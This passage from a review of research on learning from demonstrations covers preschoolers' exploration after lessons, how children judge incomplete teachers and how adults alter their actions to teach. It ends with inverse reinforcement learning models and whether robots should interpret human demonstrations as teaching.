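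The conclusion depends on the teacher knowing the toy, wanting to help and having the chance to finish. If the teacher knows only about the squeak, or always starts with it and has to leave, the child would see the same thing whether or not there was a light, so she should keep the probability that the squeak is the only function at 1/2. If the teacher knows both functions but carelessly shows one at random, the probability is 2/3, as for someone who knows the toy and is merely using it. Usually the child can't tell how far to trust the teacher. If she thinks there is an even chance that the teacher would have stopped at the squeak regardless, she should put the probability at 3/5.

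### A lesson meant for someone else

If children reason about why a teacher chose her demonstration, they should be able to learn from a lesson addressed to someone else who needs to learn the same things. In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues had 64 more preschoolers watch the squeaking tube. Some received the lesson directly. Others watched from about two metres away as the experimenter gave it to another child or to their own parent. The rest were just as far from the experimenter, who said to herself, "I like to make my toy squeak."

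| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson for herself | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson for another child | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson for her parent | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| An adult amusing herself | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children who overheard another child being taught explored almost as little as children who were taught directly. When they overheard a parent being taught, they explored as widely as when nobody was teaching. A teacher might not show the mirror to an adult who already knows about it or would find it dull, so a four-year-old can conclude little when a lesson for an adult leaves it out.

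The children may instead have paid less attention to the parent's lesson, since an unfamiliar child is more interesting to watch. Bonawitz and colleagues can't exclude this, but they note that the children learned how to make the squeak equally well in both cases. The last row matters most for distinguishing teaching from mere action. That adult clearly knew how to make the toy squeak and did it on purpose, so competence alone cannot explain why children explored less after a lesson. But she also said that she liked the squeak, which gave the children a reason for her choice unrelated to what else the toy could do. A stricter test would use a demonstrator who knew the toy but expressed no preference.

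These results also bear on Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy. The interrupted group received all the ostensive cues and still explored more, while children who overheard another child's lesson received no such cues and explored less. By this age, at least, children evidently treat these cues as one clue among several. The theory is mainly about infants, so it is compatible with preschoolers having learned to consider other evidence too.

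### The cost of not looking

A learner who treats a demonstration as teaching may therefore not only copy useless steps but also never look for things the demonstrator didn't show. The second mistake is even harder to notice than a needless tap on a box, because a child who is content with the squeak has no reason to press the button and discover that she was wrong.

Teaching can still leave children knowing more in total, even if they discover less. Children in the teaching group knew about the squeak and found 0.72 other functions on average, so they ended up knowing about 1.7 of the four. Those who had seen nothing found 1.15 of the other three, so more than half of them would also have had to find the squeak to know as many. In a later experiment with a different toy, only 2 of 18 two-year-olds discovered on their own the function that the other groups had seen. In the squeak experiment,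 the interrupted group knew the most functions, 2.3, because its children had learned one and had reason to suspect that there were more.

In this experiment the adult knew all four functions and concealed three. A good teacher with enough time would have shown them all, and a child who then stopped searching would have missed very little. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that the right balance between instruction and exploration depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely the learner is to find things alone. They suggest that a teacher could let children investigate first and instruct them afterwards.

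Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated the experiment in Hungary with 148 preschoolers and a new toy. They varied which of its four functions the adult showed, so that the result could not depend on one function, such as a squeak, being unusually entertaining. On average, children tried 4.4 kinds of action after a lesson and 6.2 after an interrupted one. They found 0.72 other functions after the lesson, the same as in the original experiment, and 1.34 after the interrupted one. The difference in functions found was just short of significant in the main analysis, but it was significant when the researchers compared the lesson with free play. Total playing time hardly differed between groups.

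They also added a group in which each child explored the toy until she found a function herself. The adult then took the toy away for a moment and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children later spent 53% of their time on that function, as much as those who had watched a lesson, but they tried 5.8 kinds of action. This fits the account of omission, because the adult had only commented on what the child chose to try, so the child could infer little from what the adult hadn't shown.

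Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration complement each other, but their data are consistent with a smaller version of the original effect. Children who received the comment tried an estimated 0.8 fewer kinds of action than those who played freely, with a margin of error from 2.3 fewer to 0.7 more.

In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) moved the task online. Children at home watched a video of a lesson or an accidental discovery, then clicked on virtual toys. The lesson did not have the expected effect. Children may have explored the toys regardless of what the teacher had shown, either because clicking takes little effort or because they expected things on a screen to respond to clicks.

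### Two-year-olds in two cultures

American preschoolers might have learned from years of adults explaining things to them that lessons tend to be complete. *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* (Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) therefore tested younger children, using a felt pyramid with a beeper, a buzzer, a mirror and a hidden picture of a duck. American two-year-olds spent 66% of their playing time on the beeper after a lesson, 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an apparent accident.

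A second experiment compared 30 American children with 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, all aged two to three and a half. Parents in such villages expect children to learn mostly by watching adults at work, and seldom teach them explicitly. The experimenter either showed the child the beeper or pressed it twice while talking on the phone, without looking at the child.

In both cultures, children spent more of their time on the beeper and tried fewer other things after the lesson than after the phone call. The Mayan children tried 4.2 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call. The American children tried 2.9 after the lesson and 5.5 after the phone call. The gap looks larger among the American children, but the difference between the cultures was not statistically significant.

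Almost none of these children had been to preschool, so the effect does not require schooling. It may still depend on how often adults address a child, which would fit Heyes's view of natural pedagogy. Among Mayan children who received the lesson, the older half spent 85% of their time on the beeper and the younger half 49%, while age made no difference among the Americans. Adults in these communities talk to children much more as the children get older, which could explain the age difference. But only 17 Mayan children received the lesson, and Shneidman and colleagues call the finding about age preliminary.

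The phone call makes the comparison less clear, because an adult who presses a toy mid-conversation may be fidgeting. Children could have distinguished an absent-minded action from a deliberate one without recognising teaching. The interrupted lesson in the first experiment is better evidence, because the adult did exactly what the teacher did until she broke off, but her sudden "Oh no" may have distracted two-year-olds from the beeper.

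It is also unclear what the toddlers concluded. Shneidman and colleagues point out that a child who keeps pressing the beeper may think that the toy does nothing else, that beeping is the most fun, or that this is how people are supposed to play with it. In all three cases, she assumes the teacher has shown everything that matters. The third explanation would link this behaviour to the rule-following that may explain why older children copy unnecessary steps.

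### From one object to the whole kind

A lesson about a toy can make a child less likely to expect it to do anything else, but more likely to expect similar toys to do the same thing. Butler and Markman tested the second effect in experiments with unexpected properties such as magnetism. Children saw the same evidence whether an adult revealed the property by accident, on purpose, or as a demonstration for them. Butler's dissertation, *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference*, reports six such experiments with 312 preschoolers, whose conclusions depended strongly on how the adult revealed the property.

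In the 2012 experiments, four-year-olds generalised the property more strongly to other objects of the kind when the adult had taught it than when she had merely acted on purpose. Three-year-olds did not show this difference. In 2014, Butler and Markman reported that preschoolers treated magnetism as defining a new kind of object, ahead of colour or shape, only if an adult had demonstrated it for their benefit. Children who saw the same thing happen by accident or for the adult's own purposes relied on appearance instead.

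The age limit is not absolute. Butler and Tomasello (2016), in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*, extended the work to younger children, who used both signs of teaching and what the adult said to generalise. Children can also generalise without a lesson. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, note that children sometimes take almost any confident, deliberate use of a new object as the right way to use it. On their account, teaching makes children rely on that conclusion more heavily.

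Four-year-olds clearly distinguish teaching from deliberate action, which fits the sticker box results, where preschoolers responded to a teacher and toddlers did not. The two-year-olds with the felt pyramid may not yet make this distinction. The experiment didn't test it, because nobody showed them an adult who was attentive, knew the toy and used it only for herself.

### Judging the teacher

Learners who rely on teachers to be complete need some protection against teachers who leave things out. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) let six- and seven-year-olds explore a toy until they had found everything it did. Some children had a toy with only a wind-up mechanism. Others had a nearly identical toy that also had lights, a spinning globe and music. A puppet teacher then showed another puppet only the wind-up mechanism. Children who knew that he had left out three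 functions rated him much less helpful than did children whose toy had only the one.

In a second experiment, the teacher then showed the child one of a new toy's four functions. Children who had seen him leave things out before explored the toy more thoroughly than children who had seen him give a complete lesson. They had adjusted how much they inferred from his omissions, which is the rational response to an unreliable teacher under the model. This also suggests that children of this age take a lesson as information about what a toy does. If they had thought it only told them how they ought to play, they would have had no reason to rate the teacher lower for leaving out a function.

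Younger children find it harder to judge a teacher who leaves something out. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, had children watch one puppet give a complete lesson and another give an incomplete one, and rate each out of 20. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the complete teacher 15.3 and the incomplete one 8.3 on average, regardless of which they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds rated the incomplete teacher lower only if they had seen the complete one first. When they saw the incomplete teacher first, they gave him about 15, much the same as the complete teacher.

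Children of the same age gave low marks to a teacher who called a ball a cup, even when they rated her first, so generosity towards the first teacher does not explain why children missed the omission. Rating a teacher who named things correctly beforehand did not help them notice it. They apparently needed to see a complete lesson before they could tell what was missing from the other. When 32 four-year-olds watched both puppets and then chose the better teacher, 72% picked the one who gave the complete lesson.

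Children as young as two act as if a toy has no functions beyond those a teacher showed them, but five-year-olds who know about three more functions do not spontaneously blame the teacher for hiding them. This is awkward for the idea that children rule out other functions by reasoning that a good teacher would have shown them. Gweon and Asaba compare this with language. Three-year-olds asked to find the friend with glasses choose the face with only glasses over one with glasses and a top hat, but children under six often accept "the boy ate some cookies" when he ate them all. Drawing an inference may be easier than noticing when somebody has broken the rule it relies on. It is also possible that the youngest children reach the conclusion more simply, by taking whatever an adult shows them as the thing to do.

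Preschoolers can make fairly fine judgements about what a teacher leaves out when they have a complete lesson for comparison. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?* (Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon, 2017), 24 children watched a series of teachers explain a toy with four functions, beginning with one who taught all of them. A teacher who had discovered all four but showed only one scored 7.8 out of 20. A teacher who showed the same function, but was interrupted by a pupil before she could find the rest, scored 11.5. A teacher who showed two of the four scored 11.9, and it made no difference whether these were the dull functions or the exciting ones. Adults also take a teacher's knowledge into account, and *Not by number alone* models their ratings as a judgement of how carefully the teacher chose what to show, given what he knew.

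A pupil can excuse a teacher for leaving out what she doesn't know, but still has as much reason to keep exploring as if the teacher had held it back on purpose. In MIT News' *The whole truth*, the psychologist Melissa Koenig asked whether children distinguish between a teacher who does not know, one who means to mislead and one who has some other reason for leaving things out. The ratings suggest that preschoolers recognise ignorance, but that experiment did not test whether they then explored more.

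Leaving things out can also be good teaching. Bass and colleagues describe an experiment with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which worked. Children preferred a teacher who showed just those three to one who also pressed the other 17, when the pupil already expected most buttons to do nothing. The first teacher saved time by relying on the pupil to infer that the rest did nothing.

Carelessness is harder to spot than ignorance, because a careless teacher may know everything and say nothing false. In the 2025 research that included the online toys, children aged three to seven also saw two teachers comment on pupils' drawings. One gave three pupils the same advice word for word, and the other gave each pupil different advice. Children who did better on tests of understanding other minds were better at identifying which teacher was not really thinking about the pupils, even after accounting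 for age. The researchers had hoped to link this skill to how children explore after a lesson, but the online toys failed to provide a usable measure. It is still unknown whether children search more widely after noticing that a teacher is careless.

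## How adults change a demonstration when they mean to teach

A child who decides that a toy does only what her teacher showed her is trusting that the teacher chose the demonstration with a learner in mind. The adults in those experiments followed a script, so the results can't show whether real teachers deserve this trust. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho and colleagues asked adults either to do or to teach the same task, and compared their actions.

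### A model of the teacher

The model begins with someone who is merely acting. She moves from one state to another, and a reward function R scores each state. Write Q*(s, a) for the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible. She chooses her actions with probability

P_acting(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a) / λ)

where λ is a number that sets how erratic she is. If it is close to 0, she nearly always takes the best action, and if it is very large, she chooses almost at random. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

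An observer sees the path, j, but does not know R. She is a literal learner, so she assumes that the person is acting, and she applies Bayes' rule:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_acting(j | R) × P(R)

Ho and colleagues treat all the possible reward functions as equally likely beforehand. This step is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

The teacher knows R and imagines this observer. He chooses a path according to how strongly it would lead her to the truth:

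P_teaching(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The teacher here is the one from the sticker-box example, except that he chooses among paths through a whole task. A larger exponent α again means that he tries harder, so he more strongly favours the most convincing path.

This formula doesn't penalize the teacher for taking a longer path. The model considers only paths that are below a maximum length and that someone simply doing the task might conceivably take, but among these the teacher would accept any detour for a slightly clearer lesson. This matters little when extra steps carry no penalty, as in these experiments, but most real teachers also have to complete the task.

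### Why one of two equally short routes teaches better

Ho and colleagues prove a simple case on a grid three squares wide and two high. A person starts in the middle of the bottom row, and her possible goals are X, the top left corner, and Y, the top right. She can reach X in two moves, by going either up and then left or left and then up.

The outer route is better evidence that the person wanted X, because someone who wanted Y would be less likely to take it by mistake. Going up is a sensible first move towards Y, so a person heading there could end up at X after one wrong turn. To reach X by the outer route, she would have to go the wrong way twice.

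As an invented example, suppose that a person who wants X takes each route 45% of the time, while a person who wants Y reaches X by mistake 4% of the time by the middle route and 1% of the time by the outer route. An observer who starts with even odds should be 92% sure of X after seeing the middle route and 98% sure after seeing the outer one. A teacher with α set to 1 would choose the outer route only slightly more often, in a ratio of 98 to 92. With α at 20, he would prefer it by about 3.5 to 1. The proof shows which route teaches better, but experiments are needed to find out how often people choose it.

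The outer route also helps an observer who is watching live, because she can already guess X after a move to the left but not after a move up.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a larger grid with three possible goals. The researchers told all of them where the reward was. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and the others earned one that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route is better for teaching, according to the model. People who were teaching took that route on an average of 1.82 of three attempts (about 61%), compared with 1.05 (35%) for those who were only trying to reach the reward.

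The model predicts no difference between teachers and actors for the third goal, but teachers zigzagged towards it more often. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have thought zigzagging was the best way to signal a direct approach to a far corner.

### Showing which tiles are safe

A learner who sees someone reach a goal can go there too, so a lesson adds little. The second experiment, also with 60 people, gave teachers something to convey that a learner could use elsewhere. Participants crossed a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue were each either safe or dangerous colours, and participants lost two points for stepping on a dangerous tile. The researchers told everyone which colours were safe. They also told the teachers that a partner would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that the partner's points would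 count towards the teacher's bonus.

People who were just doing the task took the shortest safe route. People who were teaching wandered across the safe colours, stayed on them when a white tile would have worked just as well, and stepped back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average | Acting | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after reaching the first | 82% | 87% |
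| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is higher when someone spreads their visits more evenly over more colours. Returning to a tile makes sense as a way to show that it is safe, because a person in a hurry might cross one dangerous tile and accept the loss of two points, but nobody would keep going back to it. Judging by the statistics, teachers also varied widely in how much they did this. Some people in the experiment took more than 25 steps, so a few people who returned to tiles very often may account for much of the average.

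Extra moves carried no penalty, so teachers earned as many points on their own grids as people who were only doing the task. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when it doesn't lower their own score. An expert with customers waiting would probably make fewer detours.

Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Overall, the algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the others, even though it assumes that the demonstrator is merely acting. Later researchers reused the coloured-tile data to test robots.

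### Planning to change beliefs as well as the world

A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes wants her to learn, but he also wants the shoes tied. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, extended the model to a teacher who values changes both in the world and in what the observer believes. This teacher plans ahead by predicting where each move will leave him and what a literal observer will then think. He can therefore weigh what a detour would teach against the extra effort, and he has no reason to make it if the observer is already convinced.

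This version also explains why a teacher might take a risk. Eighty people crossed a grid where they lost one point for every step and 10 for red tiles, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next square. The jumpers worked three times in four in rounds where they were strong, and one time in four in rounds where they were weak. Teachers won 50 points if a partner could tell whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and lost 50 if not.

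Teachers made more jumps than people who were acting, and the odds that each jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. Someone who jumps towards a red tile evidently expects to clear it, so even a failed attempt suggests that the tiles are strong. An observer who considered only the jumps' outcomes would miss this. In simulations, a teacher planning for such an observer made more jumps but not more risky ones. The real teachers apparently expected observers to consider what they were trying to do.

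The researchers then showed the recorded paths from both tasks to new observers. With the coloured tiles, watching a teacher instead of an actor multiplied the odds of judging a colour correctly by 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate, whether or not this was true, multiplied the odds by only 1.14. With the jumper tiles, watching a teacher more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, while telling observers that someone was teaching made no difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from the teacher's choice of path, and learners still got that benefit when they mistook teaching for mere action.

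With the coloured tiles, being told that the demonstrator was teaching raised observers' confidence about as much as watching a real teacher did, but improved their accuracy much less. A learner who wrongly believes she is watching a lesson may therefore become overconfident. In the jumper task, neither being told this nor watching a real teacher showed an effect on confidence.

Ho and colleagues also simulated an ideal observer who had to judge from the path whether the demonstrator was teaching. The observer's probability that the demonstrator was trying to inform her was about 9 percentage points higher for teachers than for actors with the coloured tiles, and about 17 points higher with the jumpers. A single demonstration therefore gave even an ideal reasoner only modest evidence of teaching.

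### Recognising a message in a movement

Eye contact and speech can show that someone is teaching, as they did in the lamp experiments, but a learner may see only the movement. Detours, repetition and exaggeration waste effort unless the person means someone to see them. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, propose that observers use this fact, taking a movement as communication when it quickly becomes clear that nobody would make it to change the physical world. A thumbs-up is an example, because the hand rarely takes that shape while handling objects. Observers may also take a repeated movement as communication if the repetition leaves everything as it was.

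They showed 30 people videos of a moving dot that represented an anthropologist walking around an island. The instructions explained that she was doing tasks in about half the videos and signalling to a helicopter in the rest. Participants rated each path from 1, definitely not communicating, to 7, definitely communicating. The researchers scored how roundabout each path was as

1 − d*/d

where d is the distance she walked and d* is the shortest distance between her starting point and her end point. Ratings rose with this score, with a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication. In another experiment, each repetition of a path added about 1.4 points to the rating, even though the total distance stayed the same.

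People's ratings depended on more than the odd shape of a path. When the researchers drew lakes on both sides of a path, so that the anthropologist had to walk that way, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99. The lakes gave her an ordinary reason for an odd route, as the blanket did for the head touch in the lamp task.

Further experiments used videos of a woman, her eyes out of frame, who paused while stirring a bowl and made a hand movement. In some versions the movement had an obvious purpose, such as wiping her hands. In others she made a similar movement where it could serve no purpose, or made the purposeful movement three times. Participants watched two versions and said in which one she was communicating, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The participants were students in the United States, Tsimane' farmer-foragers from the Bolivian Amazon, and residents of San Borja,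 the town nearest to the Tsimane'.

| Group | Chose the displaced movement | Chose the repeated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 56–58% | 61–63% |
| San Borja | 61% | 76% |
| United States | 84% | 91% |

All three groups leaned the same way, but the Tsimane' only slightly. Their answers were clearer when the researchers asked whether somebody else was in the room. They said yes in 79% of trials with displaced and repeated movements, and in 32% of trials with ordinary ones. The researchers kept 59 Tsimane' participants and excluded 26 who gave the same answer every time, so these figures describe only the people who found the task meaningful.

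### A lesson has a practical goal too

This account fits waving better than teaching. A woman who shows a child how to open a jar also opens it, so observers who recognised communication only by the absence of a practical goal would miss most demonstrations. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments treated communicative and practical goals as alternatives, although a person can hammer in a nail and show how to use a hammer at the same time.

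Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, found that a recognisable practical goal can make an action look more communicative. Thirty students watched one-second videos of everyday actions, such as drinking from a mug, and rated how communicative they were on a scale of 1 to 7. The movement was always the same, but the object was in the actress's hand, on the table within her reach, or missing. Ratings averaged 4.23 when the object was in her hand, 5.29 when it was on the table and 3.87 when it was missing. Students usually recognised the action when they could see the object, but only 42% of the time when they could not.

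Actions therefore looked most communicative to the students when they could tell what the woman would normally be doing and could see that she wasn't doing it. A teacher who uses the mug matches the middle condition, where the ratings were close to the centre of the scale. To show that she is teaching, she has to add something to an action that already makes sense.

Expert pianists exaggerate when they teach. In *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022) analysed 31 pianists who played a short passage as if for an audience and as if for students. When teaching staccato (short, detached notes), the pianists left an average gap of 134 milliseconds between notes, compared with 128 for the audience. When teaching loudness, they made bigger jumps between soft and loud but did not change the smoothness of the notes, so a learner who could hear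 the exaggeration would know which feature was being taught and which were incidental.

These changes are tiny, but musicians can detect them. In *What makes musicians infer teaching intentions?* (2022), the same three researchers asked musicians to judge whether recordings were for teaching, and the musicians did better than chance with both a simple scale and a more complex piece. With the scale, they tended to judge that slower performances and those that exaggerated the technique were for teaching. With the complex piece, only exaggerated loudness made them more likely to do so. In *Identifying others’ informative intentions from movement kinematics* (2018), observers watched points of light trace a xylophone player's movements and could also tell informative movements from purely practical ones. But the experimenters had amplified the differences, which made the task easier than watching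 a real player.

### Lessons without wasted effort

Teachers can signal their goal without making a detour. In *Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023), 80 people moved to one of three fruits on a grid, and some were also asked to help a future observer guess the fruit as early as possible. Of the 640 paths, 94% were as short as they could be, and the people who were signalling took no more moves than the rest. Among the shortest routes, they chose ones that ruled out the other fruits sooner, just as a teacher on the two-goal grid goes round the outside.

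Another 41 people watched some of these paths and judged whether each player had been signalling. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often the path had come from a player who was signalling. But they knew that some players were signalling, and Royka and colleagues leave open whether anyone would notice the signals without being alerted.

The people with the coloured tiles took a looping route because the shortest one could not show that several colours were safe. The people with the fruit took a short route because it also made the lesson clear. A learner who suspects teaching only when she sees a detour will miss lessons like the one with the fruit.

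### Clumsiness, habit and ritual

A learner can also mistake slow, repeated or exaggerated movements for teaching when they have another cause. A beginner at the piano plays slowly because he can't play faster. A carpenter may tap each board twice out of habit, and a worshipper may wash his hands three times because his religion requires it. Tominaga (2023), in *The Sound of Teaching Music*, adds that people exaggerate to coordinate with a partner. Someone carrying a table with a partner may push it slightly to show her which way he wants to go, without meaning to teach her how to carry tables.

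A wasted movement is weaker evidence of teaching when habit and clumsiness often produce the same movement. Suppose that one demonstrator in ten is teaching, and that 30% of teachers repeat a step. If only 2% of people who are merely acting do so, a repeated step raises the probability of teaching from 10% to 63%. If 10% of them do, it rises only to 25%. The result also depends on how common teaching is to begin with. Participants in the imaginary-island experiment knew that the anthropologist was communicating about half the time. From that starting point, a repeated step would raise the probability to 75%, even if 10% of people who are merely acting repeat steps. Their success is therefore a poor guide to how well people would do in a kitchen or a workshop.

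Infants interpret inefficiency in more than one way. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, showed 15-month-olds animated characters moving to a target. One took a winding path because walls left no shorter route, and another took an equally long path when a shorter one was open. If a third character had only watched them, infants looked longer when it later approached the inefficient one (17.5 seconds against 10.1), as if surprised. If it had copied both, they looked longer when it approached the efficient one (21.4 seconds against 14.0). Infants seem to see needless effort as a flaw in someone who acts alone, but as a sign of a social bond when others copy it, as in a ritual. They may have been responding to how unpredictable the path was rather than to its inefficiency, but either way the experiment gave them no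 reason to think anyone was teaching.

A wasted step is evidence of teaching only if it would help a learner. The loops on the coloured tiles would, because they showed which colours were safe. The tap on the sticker box is slight evidence against teaching. With the earlier figures, a teacher taps one time in four if the tap is useless and always if it is necessary, which averages 62.5% when both are equally likely. Someone who only wants a sticker taps half the time if the tap is useless and always if it is necessary, which averages 75%. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that she was being taught should lower that to 45% after seeing the tap. She would be wrong to take the tap as a sign of teaching because it looked odd, and then conclude that it must matter because a teacher had included it.

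A learner who knows the demonstrator can more easily tell teaching from habit. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose in *Beyond rationality* that people judge efficiency against a baseline for each individual, since everyone has quirks. Someone who has often seen the carpenter at work would then ignore his two taps and notice a third. A learner meeting him for the first time has no baseline, but she can see whether his manner changes as she improves, which a habit would not do. In an experiment Tominaga describes, parents showing their infants how to stack cups stopped exaggerating their movements once the infant succeeded, or when the infant obviously did not yet have the skill.

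## Whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it

Even an ideal observer often cannot tell from a single demonstration whether the person was teaching. A child can put off deciding, but a robot's engineer usually has to choose in advance between a literal learner, which assumes that the person is merely acting, and a pedagogic learner, which assumes that the person is teaching. The better choice depends on whether people actually teach robots and on what happens when the robot's assumption is wrong.

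### Why a person would teach a robot

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person does a task as efficiently as she can. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object that this assumption rules out much of what a helpful person would do. Someone who wants a robot to make her coffee would show it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long, rather than just make a quick cup while it watches.

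"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the situation as a game, now often called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The rules don't require her to teach, but she has a reason to, because the robot's later actions count towards her own reward.

In one of their examples, a person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and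 makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

She does better to choose one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who was merely acting would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this difference to prove that an expert's ordinary behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects ordinary behaviour.

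In this example, the whole benefit of teaching comes from her choice of what to make, and the robot gains nothing from knowing that she is teaching. If it knew, it would conclude from one of each that θ was between 0.45 and 0.55 rather than exactly 0.5, but it would still make 50 of each.

The same is true of their simulated experiment, in which a robot watched a demonstrator move around a grid and then had to collect rewards there by itself. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator visited both of the rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations, although it assumed that the demonstrator was merely acting, not teaching. It learned most when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat erratic, because a robot that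 expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between reward functions with the same best path, and one that expects random behaviour learns nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn. Their demonstrators were algorithms, though, so the experiment shows what a good teacher could achieve but doesn't test whether people teach this way.

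### A robot that expects a lesson

If people have reason to teach, a robot might do better still by expecting it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, proposed such a robot. In their model, the person chooses an action with probability

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and b is the robot's current belief about her goal θ. Q is the total reward the two can expect from there on, and β sets how reliably she picks good actions. The formula for someone who is merely acting looks similar, but there Q does not depend on b. Here an action that corrects a mistaken belief raises Q, so the person is more likely to choose it, and the robot interprets her actions accordingly.

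In their simulated kitchen example, the person wants soup, but the robot at first expects salad. On her second turn, she waits. The pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach at that point, so it switches to soup and helps her finish the meal. A literal robot sees her do exactly the same things but fails to work out what she wants, and doesn't help her finish.

With four possible recipes, the two approaches succeeded at these rates:

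| How reliably the person picks good actions | Literal robot, person acting | Pedagogic robot, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

Each robot worked with a simulated person who behaved as the robot assumed. The rise from 46% to 97% therefore combines the benefits of the person teaching and the robot expecting it. The comparison also did not test a robot with the wrong expectation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a much faster way to solve such games. In their larger problems, the simulated person again taught, and the robot again earned more when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

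Fisac and colleagues point out another difficulty. Suppose a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but reversing them also works if the person and the robot both do it. A robot that expects signals therefore also has to expect the convention the person is using.

### Four pairs and a three-line proof

Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer when the robot might be wrong about the person. They define two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

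- The acting person, H₀, pursues the goal directly.
- The literal robot, R₀, responds to H₀ as well as any robot could.
- The teaching person, H₁, chooses actions that inform the literal robot, and does at least as well with it as H₀ would.
- The pedagogic robot, R₁, responds to H₁ as well as any robot could.

Write U(H, R) for the payoff that a person and a robot share. It can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the robot's conclusions. The four possible pairs then rank as follows:

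U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to the teaching person.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the teaching person does at least as well with the literal robot as the acting person does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to the acting person.

So a literal robot that mistakes teaching for acting does at least as well as a pedagogic robot that mistakes acting for teaching. This holds for every game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The person does not have to be rational, as long as her attempts to teach do not leave the literal robot worse off.

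The ranking is lopsided because a person who is teaching designs her lesson for a literal robot. The lesson therefore suits a literal robot, even though the robot mistakes her teaching for mere action. When a pedagogic robot watches someone who is merely acting, it looks for a message in choices she made for other reasons, and nothing she does makes up for that mistake.

Their example of the lawn shows the ranking at work. When the woman keeps to the pavement, the literal robot is two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden, and the pedagogic robot is certain. Suppose, to invent a figure, that trampling a forbidden lawn is 1.2 times as bad as a detour. The literal robot crosses, because 2/3 of 1.2 is only 0.8. The pedagogic robot goes round. If the woman had walked on the grass, both would have crossed. Averaged over lawns that are forbidden half the time, the costs, measured in detours,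 are:

| | Woman is teaching | Woman is merely walking |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 0.60 | 0.60 |

### Worst cases and averages

The theorem gives a cautious designer a good reason to choose the literal robot. The worst the literal robot can do is U(H₀, R₀), and the worst the pedagogic robot can do is U(H₀, R₁), which is never better and may be much worse. The designer can rely on this guarantee without knowing how often people teach.

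A designer who cares about average results needs more information. If p is the probability that the person is teaching, the pedagogic robot does better on average when

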